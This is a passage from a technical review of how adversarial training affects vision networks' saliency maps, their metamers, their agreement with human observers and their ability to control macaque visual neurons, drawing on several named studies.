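$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-u_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u+t(x-u)\big)\,dt$$

The entries add up to the difference in score between the two images. The method passes when it uses a black image as the reference for both networks.

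### Removing pixels and retraining

A direct test of faithfulness hides the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. However, a network that has never seen images with holes may fail because of the holes themselves. Remove and retrain, or ROAR, deals with this by training a new network on the damaged images:

1. Train a network and compute its saliency map for every training and test image.
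2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value.
3. Train a new network of the same design on these images, with the original labels.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The better the map, the further accuracy should fall. Keep and retrain, or KAR, removes the lowest-ranked pixels instead, so a better map should cost less accuracy. Shah and colleagues compare the two ends of the ranking directly:

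$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy with only the top }k\%\;-\;\text{accuracy with only the bottom }k\%$$

Both accuracies come from retrained networks. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked pixels predict the label better than the highest-ranked ones.

In this example, each image has four pixels, each black or white. The first pixel always matches the label, the second matches it 80% of the time, and the other two are random. The table gives the results for three rankings of the pixels when the test removes or keeps one pixel.

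| Ranking, highest first | Top pixel removed (%) | Only top pixel kept (%) | Only bottom pixel kept (%) | DiffROAR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80 | 100 | 50 | +50 |
| 3, 4, 2, 1 | 100 | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 2, 3, 4, 1 | 100 | 80 | 100 | −20 |

The last row shows a weakness of the method. Suppose the original network uses only the second pixel. A faithful map ranks that pixel first and ties the other three. If the tie-break puts the first pixel last, the map gets a negative score even though it describes the network perfectly.

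Retraining therefore measures where the information about the label lies. It shows what the original network uses only if the new network learns the same features, which Shah and colleagues name as their main assumption. They also note that the test is useless when every pixel carries the same information. The shape of the removed region may also reveal the class, because the pixels a robust network's map selects can trace the object's outline.

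Kim and colleagues applied ROAR and KAR to small CIFAR-10 networks, which reached 73.6% clean accuracy with standard training. They trained networks at many budgets in both norms, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and scored each map by how far its accuracy curve lay from that of a random ranking. Larger training budgets gave higher scores for both the plain gradient of the loss and gradient × input, except for plain gradients from ℓ2-trained networks under KAR.

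The scores fell almost steadily as clean accuracy rose, which Kim and colleagues describe as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But a larger perturbation budget both lowers accuracy and raises the score, so the two would move in opposite directions even if neither affected the other. At the same accuracy, ℓ2 training did better under ROAR and ℓ∞ training did better under KAR. Kim and colleagues infer that ℓ2 maps are better at finding important pixels and ℓ∞ maps at finding unimportant ones, which fits the sparser gradients that ℓ∞ training produces.

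Shah and colleagues found larger differences on more datasets. They tested fully connected networks on house numbers and Fashion-MNIST, a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on 80,000 ImageNet photographs grouped into ten broad classes. They ran each setting five times. For the two standard ResNets, DiffROAR was negative whenever the test kept less than about 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for recognising the object than those with the smallest. The robust ResNets had positive scores, which rose with the training budget.

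In one robust network for classifying house numbers, keeping the 5% of pixels ranked highest by the saliency map gave about 40 percentage points more accuracy than keeping the lowest-ranked 5%. With 20% of pixels kept, the gap for three other convolutional architectures was roughly −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 points after adversarial training with perturbations of up to 6/255.

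Standard gradients were not always bad. The standard house-number network also had positive scores, and without retraining, both the standard and the robust fully connected networks passed. The ResNet finding is strong evidence that robust gradients locate pixels with information about the label. It is weaker evidence that standard gradients are a poor guide to what standard networks use, because those networks may rely on faint patterns spread over so many pixels that no small set of pixels is useful alone.

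### BlockMNIST, where the signal is known

To avoid depending on retraining, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where each image's class information was. Each image has two blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in half the images and at the bottom in the rest.

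Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy. Blacking out the square changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently relied on the digit. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both the square and the digit, while those of the robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. To test the idea, they trained standard networks on a version of the dataset with the digit always on top, and the gradients highlighted only the digit. Leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten.

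The leaking gradient is a correct derivative, because drawing part of a digit over the square would change the score. But a large gradient there isn't evidence that the network relied on what the square contains now.

They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified task. In the task's simplest form, each input has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, equals the label (+1 or −1), and the other nine are zero. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large at all five positions where the signal can appear and zero at the other five. In an experiment, a standard network with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way, while one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 highlighted only the position that held the signal.

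A small calculation suggests why. The simplest classifier adds up the first five values. If the third value is 1, the score is 1 and the gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) over those positions. An attacker can lower each value by 0.35, which brings the score to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and changes the answer. A robust network can instead ignore any value between −0.35 and 0.35 and count only the excess:

| Network | Score, clean | Score, attacked | Gradient on the clean input |
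|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the values | 1.00 | −0.75 | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Sum of the excess over 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |

The dead zone that stops the attack also removes the leakage, because a small change at an empty position no longer affects the score. Shah and colleagues do not establish how adversarial training prevents leakage in deeper networks.

Five methods besides plain gradients also leaked on standard networks but not on robust ones: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image), layer-wise relevance propagation (which distributes the score backward through the layers) and occlusion (which covers one patch at a time). BlockMNIST images are much simpler than photographs, but they give the clearest evidence that robust training can make a saliency map more faithful, because the comparison doesn't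 depend on anyone's idea of what the map should look like.

### Concise attributions

A map that marks fewer pixels is easier to read. In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured how concentrated the maps were with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal importance and close to 1 when one pixel has nearly all of it. They compared adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on the weights, a standard way to make a model sparse. The table shows the change in the Gini index of integrated gradients relative to standard training, and the loss of clean accuracy.

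| Dataset | Adversarial: Gini | Adversarial: accuracy lost (points) | ℓ1 penalty: Gini | ℓ1 penalty: accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +0.06 | 0.8 | +0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +0.06 | 4.7 | +0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +0.081 | 0.57 | +0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushrooms (tabular) | +0.06 | 2.5 | +0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spam (tabular) | +0.17 | 0.9 | +0.15 | 0.1 |

On the tabular data, where the models had a single layer, the weight penalty worked about as well as adversarial training. It did little in the image networks, so sparse weights don't explain the sparse maps there. This agrees with Lunk and colleagues' analysis, in which ℓ∞ training acts on the gradient itself. DeepSHAP, another attribution method, gave similar results on digits and clothing.

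Chalasani and colleagues also proved an exact link with stability for single-layer models with the usual losses:

$$L(x,y)+\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta,y)$$

Here IG^L(x, x′) divides the change in loss between x and x′ among the pixels. The worst alteration moves every pixel in the direction that increases the loss, so all the shares are positive and add up to the total increase. Adversarial training is then equivalent to standard training with a penalty on these shares. But the shares describe the change from one image to another, so they are only a proxy for the difference between the two images' saliency maps.

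Neither result concerns faithfulness. A map that marked one random pixel in each image would have an almost perfect Gini index. *Formal explanations* are concise but stricter. Each is a set of pixels that, if kept fixed, provably guarantees the prediction while the other pixels vary within a limit. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) finds that these sets tend to be smaller for an adversarially trained digit network. This partly reflects the network's robustness, because a network that tolerates changes to more pixels needs fewer of them fixed.

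### Stability and what people prefer

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured several properties on the same networks. For each dataset, they used 1,000 test images that every network classified correctly. One of the datasets, ImageNette, is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Each pair of numbers gives the standard network's result, then the robust network's.

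| Dataset and method | Sparsity (Gini, higher is sparser) | Relative output stability (lower is better) | Faithfulness (ROAD, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.54 → 0.74 | 11.03 → 13.12 | 0.22 → 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 7.26 → 9.19 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.49 → 0.68 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 0.20 → 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 4.25 → 4.48 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
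| ImageNette, gradient | 0.51 → 0.53 | 2.74 → 2.88 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 5.56 → 5.60 | 0.33 → 0.40 |

The robust networks' maps were sparser and changed less under random noise that didn't alter the prediction. But their relative output stability, which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, was worse in every row of the table. Bhusal and colleagues therefore conclude that robust maps can change even when the network's output barely does.

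Robust networks may score worse partly because the score divides the change in the saliency map by the change in the logits. Suppose noise changes a standard network's map by 20% and its logits by 0.5, a ratio of 0.4. If the same noise changes a robust network's map by only 10% and its logits by 0.1, the ratio is 1.0. The robust network's map is more stable, but its score is worse because adversarial training stabilized the logits even more than the map. The noise test is a better measure of whether similar images have similar maps.

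ROAD removes highly ranked pixels and measures how quickly the network's accuracy drops. It does not retrain the network, so it tests the same one that produced the map. The gains on this test are modest, with plain gradients improving only on CIFAR-10 and integrated gradients on two of the three datasets. The ImageNette figures also come from a network that was hardly robust (12.2% accuracy under PGD) and had lost 25 points of clean accuracy.

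Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the activations after an early layer. With plain gradients, the block improved output stability from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST but only from 2.55 to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. They showed gradient maps from all three kinds of network to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, who rated them from 1 to 5.

| | Standard | Robust | Robust with blurring |
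|---|---|---|---|
| The map gives enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| The map makes me trust the classification | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand (%) | 15 | 27 | 58 |

The students clearly preferred the robust maps, though some found those without blurring "sharper but incomplete". They couldn't check whether a map matched the network's reasoning, so their ratings measure how plausible the maps looked, and higher trust is an improvement only if the maps are accurate.

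### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a more basic objection. Adding any single function g(x) of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in the earlier energy example, but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g.

In the three-pixel network from the first section, the cat score had a gradient of (6, −3, 0). If the network also has a dog score, adding 10x₃ to both scores would leave every prediction the same but change the cat gradient to (6, −3, 10). The third pixel would go from black to the brightest in the map.

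*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this using Grad-CAM on VGG19, an ImageNet network. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap by weighting a layer's activation maps by their average gradients. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the logits always highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

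Taking the gradient of the loss or of a log-probability removes this loophole, because g cancels out. Shah and colleagues got the same pattern of results with loss gradients, so their findings don't depend on the loophole. Theorem 2 of Srinivas and colleagues, on the best possible classifier, also concerns log-probabilities.

One weakness of loss gradients is that they can change a lot when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this by adding a small, high-frequency wave, a·sin(mx), to the loss. With a = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the wave changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by up to 10.

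Robust training doesn't close either loophole completely. Adversarial training with cross-entropy also depends only on the probabilities, so adding g to every logit of a robust network leaves its robustness unchanged. The tiny wave would raise the worst-case loss by at most 0.001, so the training objective barely penalises it, although the wave could obscure gradients that PGD needs.

Robustness does limit the average slope over the budget. Suppose the ℓ∞ budget is 0.03 and the loss stays between 0.1 and 0.3 for every permitted alteration. The average slope across a pixel's permitted range is then at most 0.2/0.06, or about 3.3. The wave can add only 0.002/0.06, or about 0.03, to that average, despite its local slope of 10. Robustness therefore restricts gradients averaged over a neighbourhood more tightly than the gradient at a single point. This favours averaging methods such as SmoothGrad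 when someone might have tampered with the network.

Nothing in ordinary training encourages such tricks, so Srinivas and Fleuret ask why gradients have any recognisable structure at all. They suggest it is because a classifier's logits implicitly define a model of images, as Grathwohl and colleagues also described, and this model roughly matches real images. To test this, they trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 with a term that improves the image model, a term that worsens it, or a penalty on the gradient's size. Improving the image model or penalising the gradient made the gradients clearer, and worsening the image model made them noisier, while accuracy stayed between 72% and 78%. A gradient's appearance can therefore change a lot without a comparable change in accuracy.

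Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to hide from the same standard network. Gradients from the network trained as a better image model, and from the one with the gradient penalty, were more reliable than the standard network's own gradients for identifying pixels it could do without. A map from another network can hardly describe the standard network's internal computation, so a high score on such tests may mean only that the map locates the object. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has similar effects, but they didn't test this.

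### Training the explanation as well

Robust networks can rely on misleading backgrounds even more than standard ones, as Moayeri and colleagues found. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, argue that methods which only stabilise the map don't solve this, because a map can stay fixed on the wrong region. They add the map to the training objective:

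$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{expl}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{mix}}$$

In Chen and colleagues' method, the loss term L_adv keeps the output and the Grad-CAM map similar on clean and attacked images. L_expl penalises differences between the map and a mask of the regions that should matter, and L_mix regularises the network on blends of images. On eight datasets with shifted conditions or misleading cues, they report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time.

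Once the map is part of the training objective, however, its agreement with the mask is no longer independent evidence of what the network uses. A network might learn to produce the required map while still using the background. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how predictions change when they remove or keep only the highlighted region. Moving the same objects onto new backgrounds would be a stronger test, because it doesn't involve the map.

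### Where the evidence supports a gain

The best-supported use of a robust network's map is to locate the parts of an image that carry information about the class. Plain gradients have the most evidence, from DiffROAR, ROAR and BlockMNIST. Gradient × input did even better in Kim and colleagues' tests, but it depends on how the file stores colours. Integrated gradients showed no leakage on BlockMNIST, and there is good evidence that adversarial training makes their maps sparser and some evidence that it makes them more faithful. The evidence for DeepSHAP covers only sparseness. The evidence for Grad-CAM comes from networks trained to produce the desired map, so it is weak evidence about adversarial training alone.

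The case for using robust models' saliency maps is weaker when the goal is to find out whether a network relies on a misleading cue. The tests mostly give higher scores to maps that mark the object, but if a network uses the background, a faithful map should mark the background. An experiment could settle this by planting a cue, confirming that the network uses it, and checking whether the map marks it. Until then, it is safer to change the suspected region and see whether the prediction changes, as in the work with region-limited counterfactual images.

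A robust network's map also can't explain the decisions of a standard network already in use, since the two may rely on different features. A map of logit gradients isn't adequate proof of good behaviour when it comes from a developer with a reason to hide something. Most of these tests used small images or ten broad classes, and nearly all the networks were convolutional or fully connected. Large vision transformers, which now lead the robustness benchmarks on ImageNet, still need the same tests.

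## Comparisons with human observers and primate neurons

The students who rated saliency maps could judge only how convincing the maps looked. In other experiments, people answer questions that can be scored, such as which object appears in a picture made with a network. If people and the network respond to the same things, people should recognise what the network recognises. Neuroscientists have similarly recorded how monkeys' neurons respond to images designed with a network. In most of these studies, robust networks were closer to primate vision than standard ones. In the most demanding test so far, robust networks still classified many images differently from people.

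### Metamers

Two images are metamers for a network if they differ but produce the same activations in a given layer. The two three-pixel images in the section on inversion are an example. If people see the two images as different objects, the layer's activations lack information that people use to tell them apart.

Adversarial training doesn't directly address this problem, because it penalises a network for reacting to changes that people ignore, but not for ignoring changes that people notice. It was therefore unclear whether people would find the metamers of robust networks easier to recognise.

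Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, using 400 photographs in 16 categories. They started each metamer from random noise and changed it in 24,000 gradient steps until the network's activations matched those for a photograph, as in the inversion experiments. They kept an image only if the match was far closer than chance and the network gave it the same label as the photograph. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

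People recognised metamers from the early layers of ten standard networks but did little better than guessing on those from the last layers. Last-layer metamers from networks trained without labels were nearly as hard to recognise. Training on restyled photographs, which makes a network rely less on texture, didn't make its metamers easier to recognise either.

Every version of adversarial training the group tried made metamers easier for people to recognise. Twenty participants judged metamers from ResNet-50s and another twenty judged those from AlexNets. The effect size, partial eta squared, was about 0.85 or higher in every comparison with a standard network. This measure runs from 0 to 1, and a value this high means the gain was very consistent across participants, though it doesn't measure how many more images they recognised. Training on random alterations of the same size brought no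 such gain. Late-layer metamers from robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs, and participants had only 16 options, which makes it easier to guess correctly from a rough outline.

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise, and not only by reducing noise in the images. Feather and colleagues tested this by making new metamers from a standard AlexNet with a penalty that kept the images smooth. People recognised these more often than the standard network's original metamers but less often than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet.

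However, more robust networks didn't reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though 25 networks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. The group also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One blurred its activations slightly before reducing their resolution, and the other began with fixed filters and noise modelled on the brain's first visual area. People found the blurring network's metamers much easier to recognise.

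Like people, other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50 but did better with those from robust networks. Their average accuracy on a set of metamers closely tracked human accuracy. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of a standard network's invariance is specific to that network, and that adversarial training removes some of it. This agrees with the earlier finding that robust networks represent one another's inverted images more similarly.

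Recognisable metamers are necessary for a close match with human vision but aren't enough, because a network that just copied its input would pass the test perfectly. The test also covers a whole layer at once, so it can't show whether a person could work out what any single unit responds to.

### Which training choices matter

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2023) compared several architectures and training methods. They also inverted representations, starting from a noisy image, and asked people whether the result looked more like the target picture or the starting noise. They used 100 images per network and three participants per survey. The table shows how often people chose the target.

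| Network | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-10, robust (%) | ImageNet, standard (%) | ImageNet, robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 96.0 | 0.0 | 93.2 |
| ResNet-50 | not tested | not tested | 5.3 | 99.5 |
| VGG16 | 0.2 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.2 | 82.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DenseNet-121 | 9.8 | 98.7 | not tested | not tested |

The differences are very large, but the task is easy because a faint trace of the target is enough for people to choose it over random noise. In a harder task, people matched each result to one of three similar photographs. They were right 97% of the time for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 33% for guessing.

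On CIFAR-10, the robust VGG16 did far worse than the robust ResNet-18, although their accuracy under attack was almost the same (48.4% and 50.9%). Nanda and colleagues recommend architectures with residual (shortcut) connections. But VGG16, which has none, did as well as the ResNets on ImageNet, so this advice may apply only to small images.

To compare more networks, they replaced the participants with LPIPS, a program for comparing pictures that Srinivas and colleagues also used. LPIPS ranked networks in roughly the same order as people did but gave much lower scores, such as 54% for the robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 99.5% from people. By this measure, ordinary augmentation such as flips and colour changes helped some robust networks and harmed none. Standard networks didn't improve even with strong augmentation. Contrastive learning, which uses no labels, gave the best results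 when combined with adversarial examples, at least in the early and middle stages of training.

Nanda and colleagues then searched for the worst case by adding a term to the inversion that favours images unlike the target, as measured by LPIPS. The LPIPS-based score of the robust ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 51% to 14%, and that of the robust ResNet-18 fell from 42% to almost zero. Robust networks therefore also seem to have metamers that look nothing like the target, which an ordinary search rarely finds. But LPIPS both guided the search and scored the results, and no participants judged these images, so some of the drop could come from errors in LPIPS. The published examples do look completely unlike their targets, however.

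### Alterations that change what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether image changes that affect a network's classifications also affect people's. Metamers instead test whether people notice changes that leave a network's response the same. The study used four ResNet-50s, one standard and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10, to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal. Some alterations were meant only to stop the network from choosing the correct class, while others were meant to make it choose a specific wrong class. The 119 online participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and picked one of the nine animals.

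The table gives approximate results for alterations with an ℓ2 length of up to 30.

| Source of the alteration | People abandon the original class | People choose the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | Rarely | No more often than for unaltered images |
| Robust network, budget 3 | 90% | 60% |
| Blending in a photograph of the intended class | Not reported | No more often than for unaltered images |

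Random guessing would match the intended class 11% of the time. All the alterations had the same size limit, so the robust network must have produced more effective ones. The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where 55% of answers matched the intended class, and on images of pure noise, where 70% did.

A budget of 30 is large for adversarial training. It is ten times the budget used to train the network, and it allows every value in the image to change by about 20 levels out of 255. The researchers call it small because random noise of that size doesn't stop people from recognising objects, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. The altered pictures often contain visible features of the new animal, so many participants were probably describing what they saw rather than being tricked.

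People were still less sensitive to the alterations than networks were. Gaziv and colleagues showed the same images to a second robust ResNet-50, trained from a different random start. People needed alterations about twice as large to abandon the original class as often as this network did. Alterations from the network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3, and raising the budget to 10 did not increase the effect further. Alterations from networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also much less effective at leading people to a chosen class.

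### Recordings from monkeys

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the highest stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Its neurons are more sensitive to small image changes than the stability of human perception would suggest. According to Gaziv and colleagues, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that recording sites in the monkey visual system were about as sensitive to adversarial changes as units in the matching layers of robust networks. The robust networks could also predict very small changes that would strongly affect the monkeys' neurons.

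Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used this sensitivity to control neurons. They ran six experiments on three macaques, usually with about ten recording sites in IT, each of which picked up several neighbouring neurons. Each experiment took two days:

1. On the first day, they recorded each site's responses to more than 10,000 photographs.
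2. Overnight, they fitted a model that predicts these responses from a layer of a robust ResNet-50.
3. They used PGD on this model to alter new photographs, aiming to raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, while leaving the others unchanged.
4. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and compared the responses.

In one set of seven neural sites, researchers altered photographs to target three sites in turn. The targeted sites' responses rose by an average of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations of each site's normal responses to photographs. One site fired between 54 and 294 times per second for ordinary photographs but averaged 514 for the altered ones. The other sites' responses mostly changed little.

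Raising activity at a combination of sites was harder. Across four experiments, activity moved by an average of 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, about 2.6 times the typical size of the side effects on a single image. Averaging over images raised this ratio to 4.9, because the side effects differed between images and partly cancelled out. The model had predicted stronger and more precise control. The averages may also overstate how well the method works for a typical combination, because in three of the four experiments, eight of the ten target combinations were those the model rated easiest to reach.

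The researchers could barely see the alterations, though they didn't test visibility formally. If they are right, activity in IT can change a great deal without an obvious change in what a person sees. They designed every alteration with a robust network, so the results can't show that a standard network would have failed.

Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, recording from two macaques' face patches, the parts of IT that respond strongly to faces. Models based on a standard and a robust ResNet-50 predicted the responses to new photographs about equally well. The group then used each model to make 11 versions of each of ten photographs, designed to move a recording site's response in even steps from below its usual level to above it. The table shows the average correlation between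 the intended and recorded responses at the five most reliable sites in each monkey.

| | Standard ResNet-50 | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| First monkey | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Second monkey | 0.31 | 0.71 |

They also made images for which one model predicted strong firing and the other weak firing. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the recorded responses. Ten sites in face patches are a small sample, but the difference was large and appeared in both monkeys.

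Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, summarises a larger study that used the same method and found similar results. It recorded from IT and earlier visual areas in five macaques and used models based on ten networks. Adversarially trained ResNets and vision transformers consistently moved neural responses as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. Reznik and colleagues also cite a 2026 preprint by Prince and colleagues as showing that robust networks give stronger neural control than standard ones.

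Two models can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they control it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, offer an explanation based on linear regression. Suppose an image has two features and a neuron responds only to the first, so its true weights are (1, 0). Across photographs, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1, while the second, a kind of fine detail, has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A model that wrongly learns the weights (1, 5) still predicts the neuron's responses to photographs almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.99, because the second feature hardly varies.

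The error becomes serious when the model is used to design an image. The alteration that most efficiently raises the predicted response changes the second feature five times as much as the first. If this alteration has length 1, it raises the predicted response by 5.1 but the neuron's actual response by only 0.2. An alteration of the same length designed with the right weights would raise the actual response by 1.

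This fits another finding by Wang and colleagues, that models which fail at control tend to add fine detail that has little effect on neurons. It also suggests why robust networks do better, since adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to changes that lead away from natural images. However, the theory is about the fitted weights and isn't a test of the effect of adversarial training.

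Accurate predictions of neural responses to ordinary photographs are therefore weak evidence that a network works like the brain. Feather and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from metamers. Across 26 networks, they found no significant correlation between how well people recognised a network's metamers and the network's score on a standard benchmark for predicting neural responses.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

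In the experiments on neurons and animal photographs, researchers changed an image until a network's response changed, then checked whether people or monkeys responded too. Reznik and colleagues instead looked for images that two robust networks classify differently, known as controversial stimuli, and asked people which network was right.

Earlier work had used this method with small images. When one network was robust and the other was not, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, the images often looked like nothing at all. To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, instead of changing pixels directly. For each image, they assigned one class to each network, such as "lion" to ResNet-101 and "race car" to Swin-L. They then looked for generator inputs x that minimise

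$$-\log p_1(\text{lion}\mid G(x))-\log p_2(\text{race car}\mid G(x))$$

where G is the generator, and p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities. The sum is low only if both networks are confident in their different answers. The search tries 22 variations at a time and moves towards the best ones, so it needs no gradients and masked gradients can't mislead it.

The group used the four robust ImageNet networks in the earlier benchmark table and eight classes. This gave six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes. For each combination of network pair and class pair, they kept the three most controversial images, 1,008 in all. Sixty participants each judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence, so every image received ten judgements.

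| Predictor of a participant's choice | Correct predictions (%) |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on images made against them | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| The same networks, on images made against the others | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7 to 73.2 |
| Majority of the other participants, on images made against each network | 85.0 to 86.8 |

The first row appears to show a complete failure, which unclear pictures don't explain. Even on images where all ten participants agreed, the four networks matched people's choices only 45% to 55% of the time. They did no better when participants were certain of their answers. A score that also used confidence showed a weak relation with people's choices for the two convolutional networks and no clear relation for the two transformers.

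### Why the four networks scored near chance

How the group selected the images explains much of this result. As pictures change gradually from a lion to a race car, for example, people and two networks might switch their answers at different points.

| Share of race car in the picture | People | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40% | Lion | Lion | Lion |
| 40 to 50% | Lion | Race car | Lion |
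| 50 to 65% | Race car | Race car | Lion |
| 65 to 100% | Race car | Race car | Race car |

Over the whole range, network A agrees with people 90% of the time and network B 85%. But a search for pictures on which the networks disagree finds only those between 40% and 65%, where A agrees with people 60% of the time and B 40%. Making both networks more human-like would shrink this range, but a search could still find pictures inside it, and the two scores would still add up to 100%.

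In the real experiment too, the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them. Average agreement across all four networks therefore has to be 50%, whatever people choose. The result doesn't show that robust networks in general agree with people only at chance level.

The results show that none of the four networks is much closer to people than the others. No network clearly beat any other, and the scores within pairs ranged only from 42.1% to 57.9%. The experiment could have detected a closer network. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one of the four, with a realistic amount of disagreement among participants, that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on the images made against it.

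The 17 other networks give a fairer comparison with people because the group didn't use them to make or select the images. Their scores don't have to average 50%, and all of them could have matched people as well as people matched one another. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time, a gap of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Pairs of these networks agreed only 67.2% of the time, so they don't simply share one non-human way of classifying the images.

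Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones weren't closer to people, and neither were the larger or more accurate ones. This matches the result for metamers, where adversarial training helped but the degree of robustness didn't predict how much it helped.

The 14-point gap probably overstates the difference on ordinary photographs. Every image came from a search for images on which robust networks disagree, and the 17 networks share training data, and often architectures, with the four that guided the search. Nobody can run the same kind of search for images on which two people disagree. Participants also had to choose one of two labels, even if a picture looked like neither.

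### How close correspondence and disagreement can coexist

In the lion example, people and the networks all change their answers once the picture has fully become a race car, but they switch at different points. The same could be true of real images. A large enough change designed with a robust network adds features that people also use, so people often change their answers too. People and networks can still have different boundaries between classes, which fits the finding that people need alterations about twice as large as those a second robust network needs.

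Adversarial training does little to determine where those boundaries lie, because pictures that are part lion and part race car are far outside the perturbation budget around any training photograph. A network can fully satisfy the training objective and still classify such pictures differently from people.

The studies also used different networks. Most of the evidence for closer correspondence comes from ResNets trained against ℓ2 attacks, whereas Reznik and colleagues tested only networks from the ℓ∞ benchmark at 4/255. The norm may matter, since networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were worse at changing what people saw. The 21 networks they tested also included no standard ones, so their experiment can't show whether adversarial training brought these networks closer to people. The images and human judgements are public, so anyone can run standard and ℓ2-trained networks on them to find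 out.
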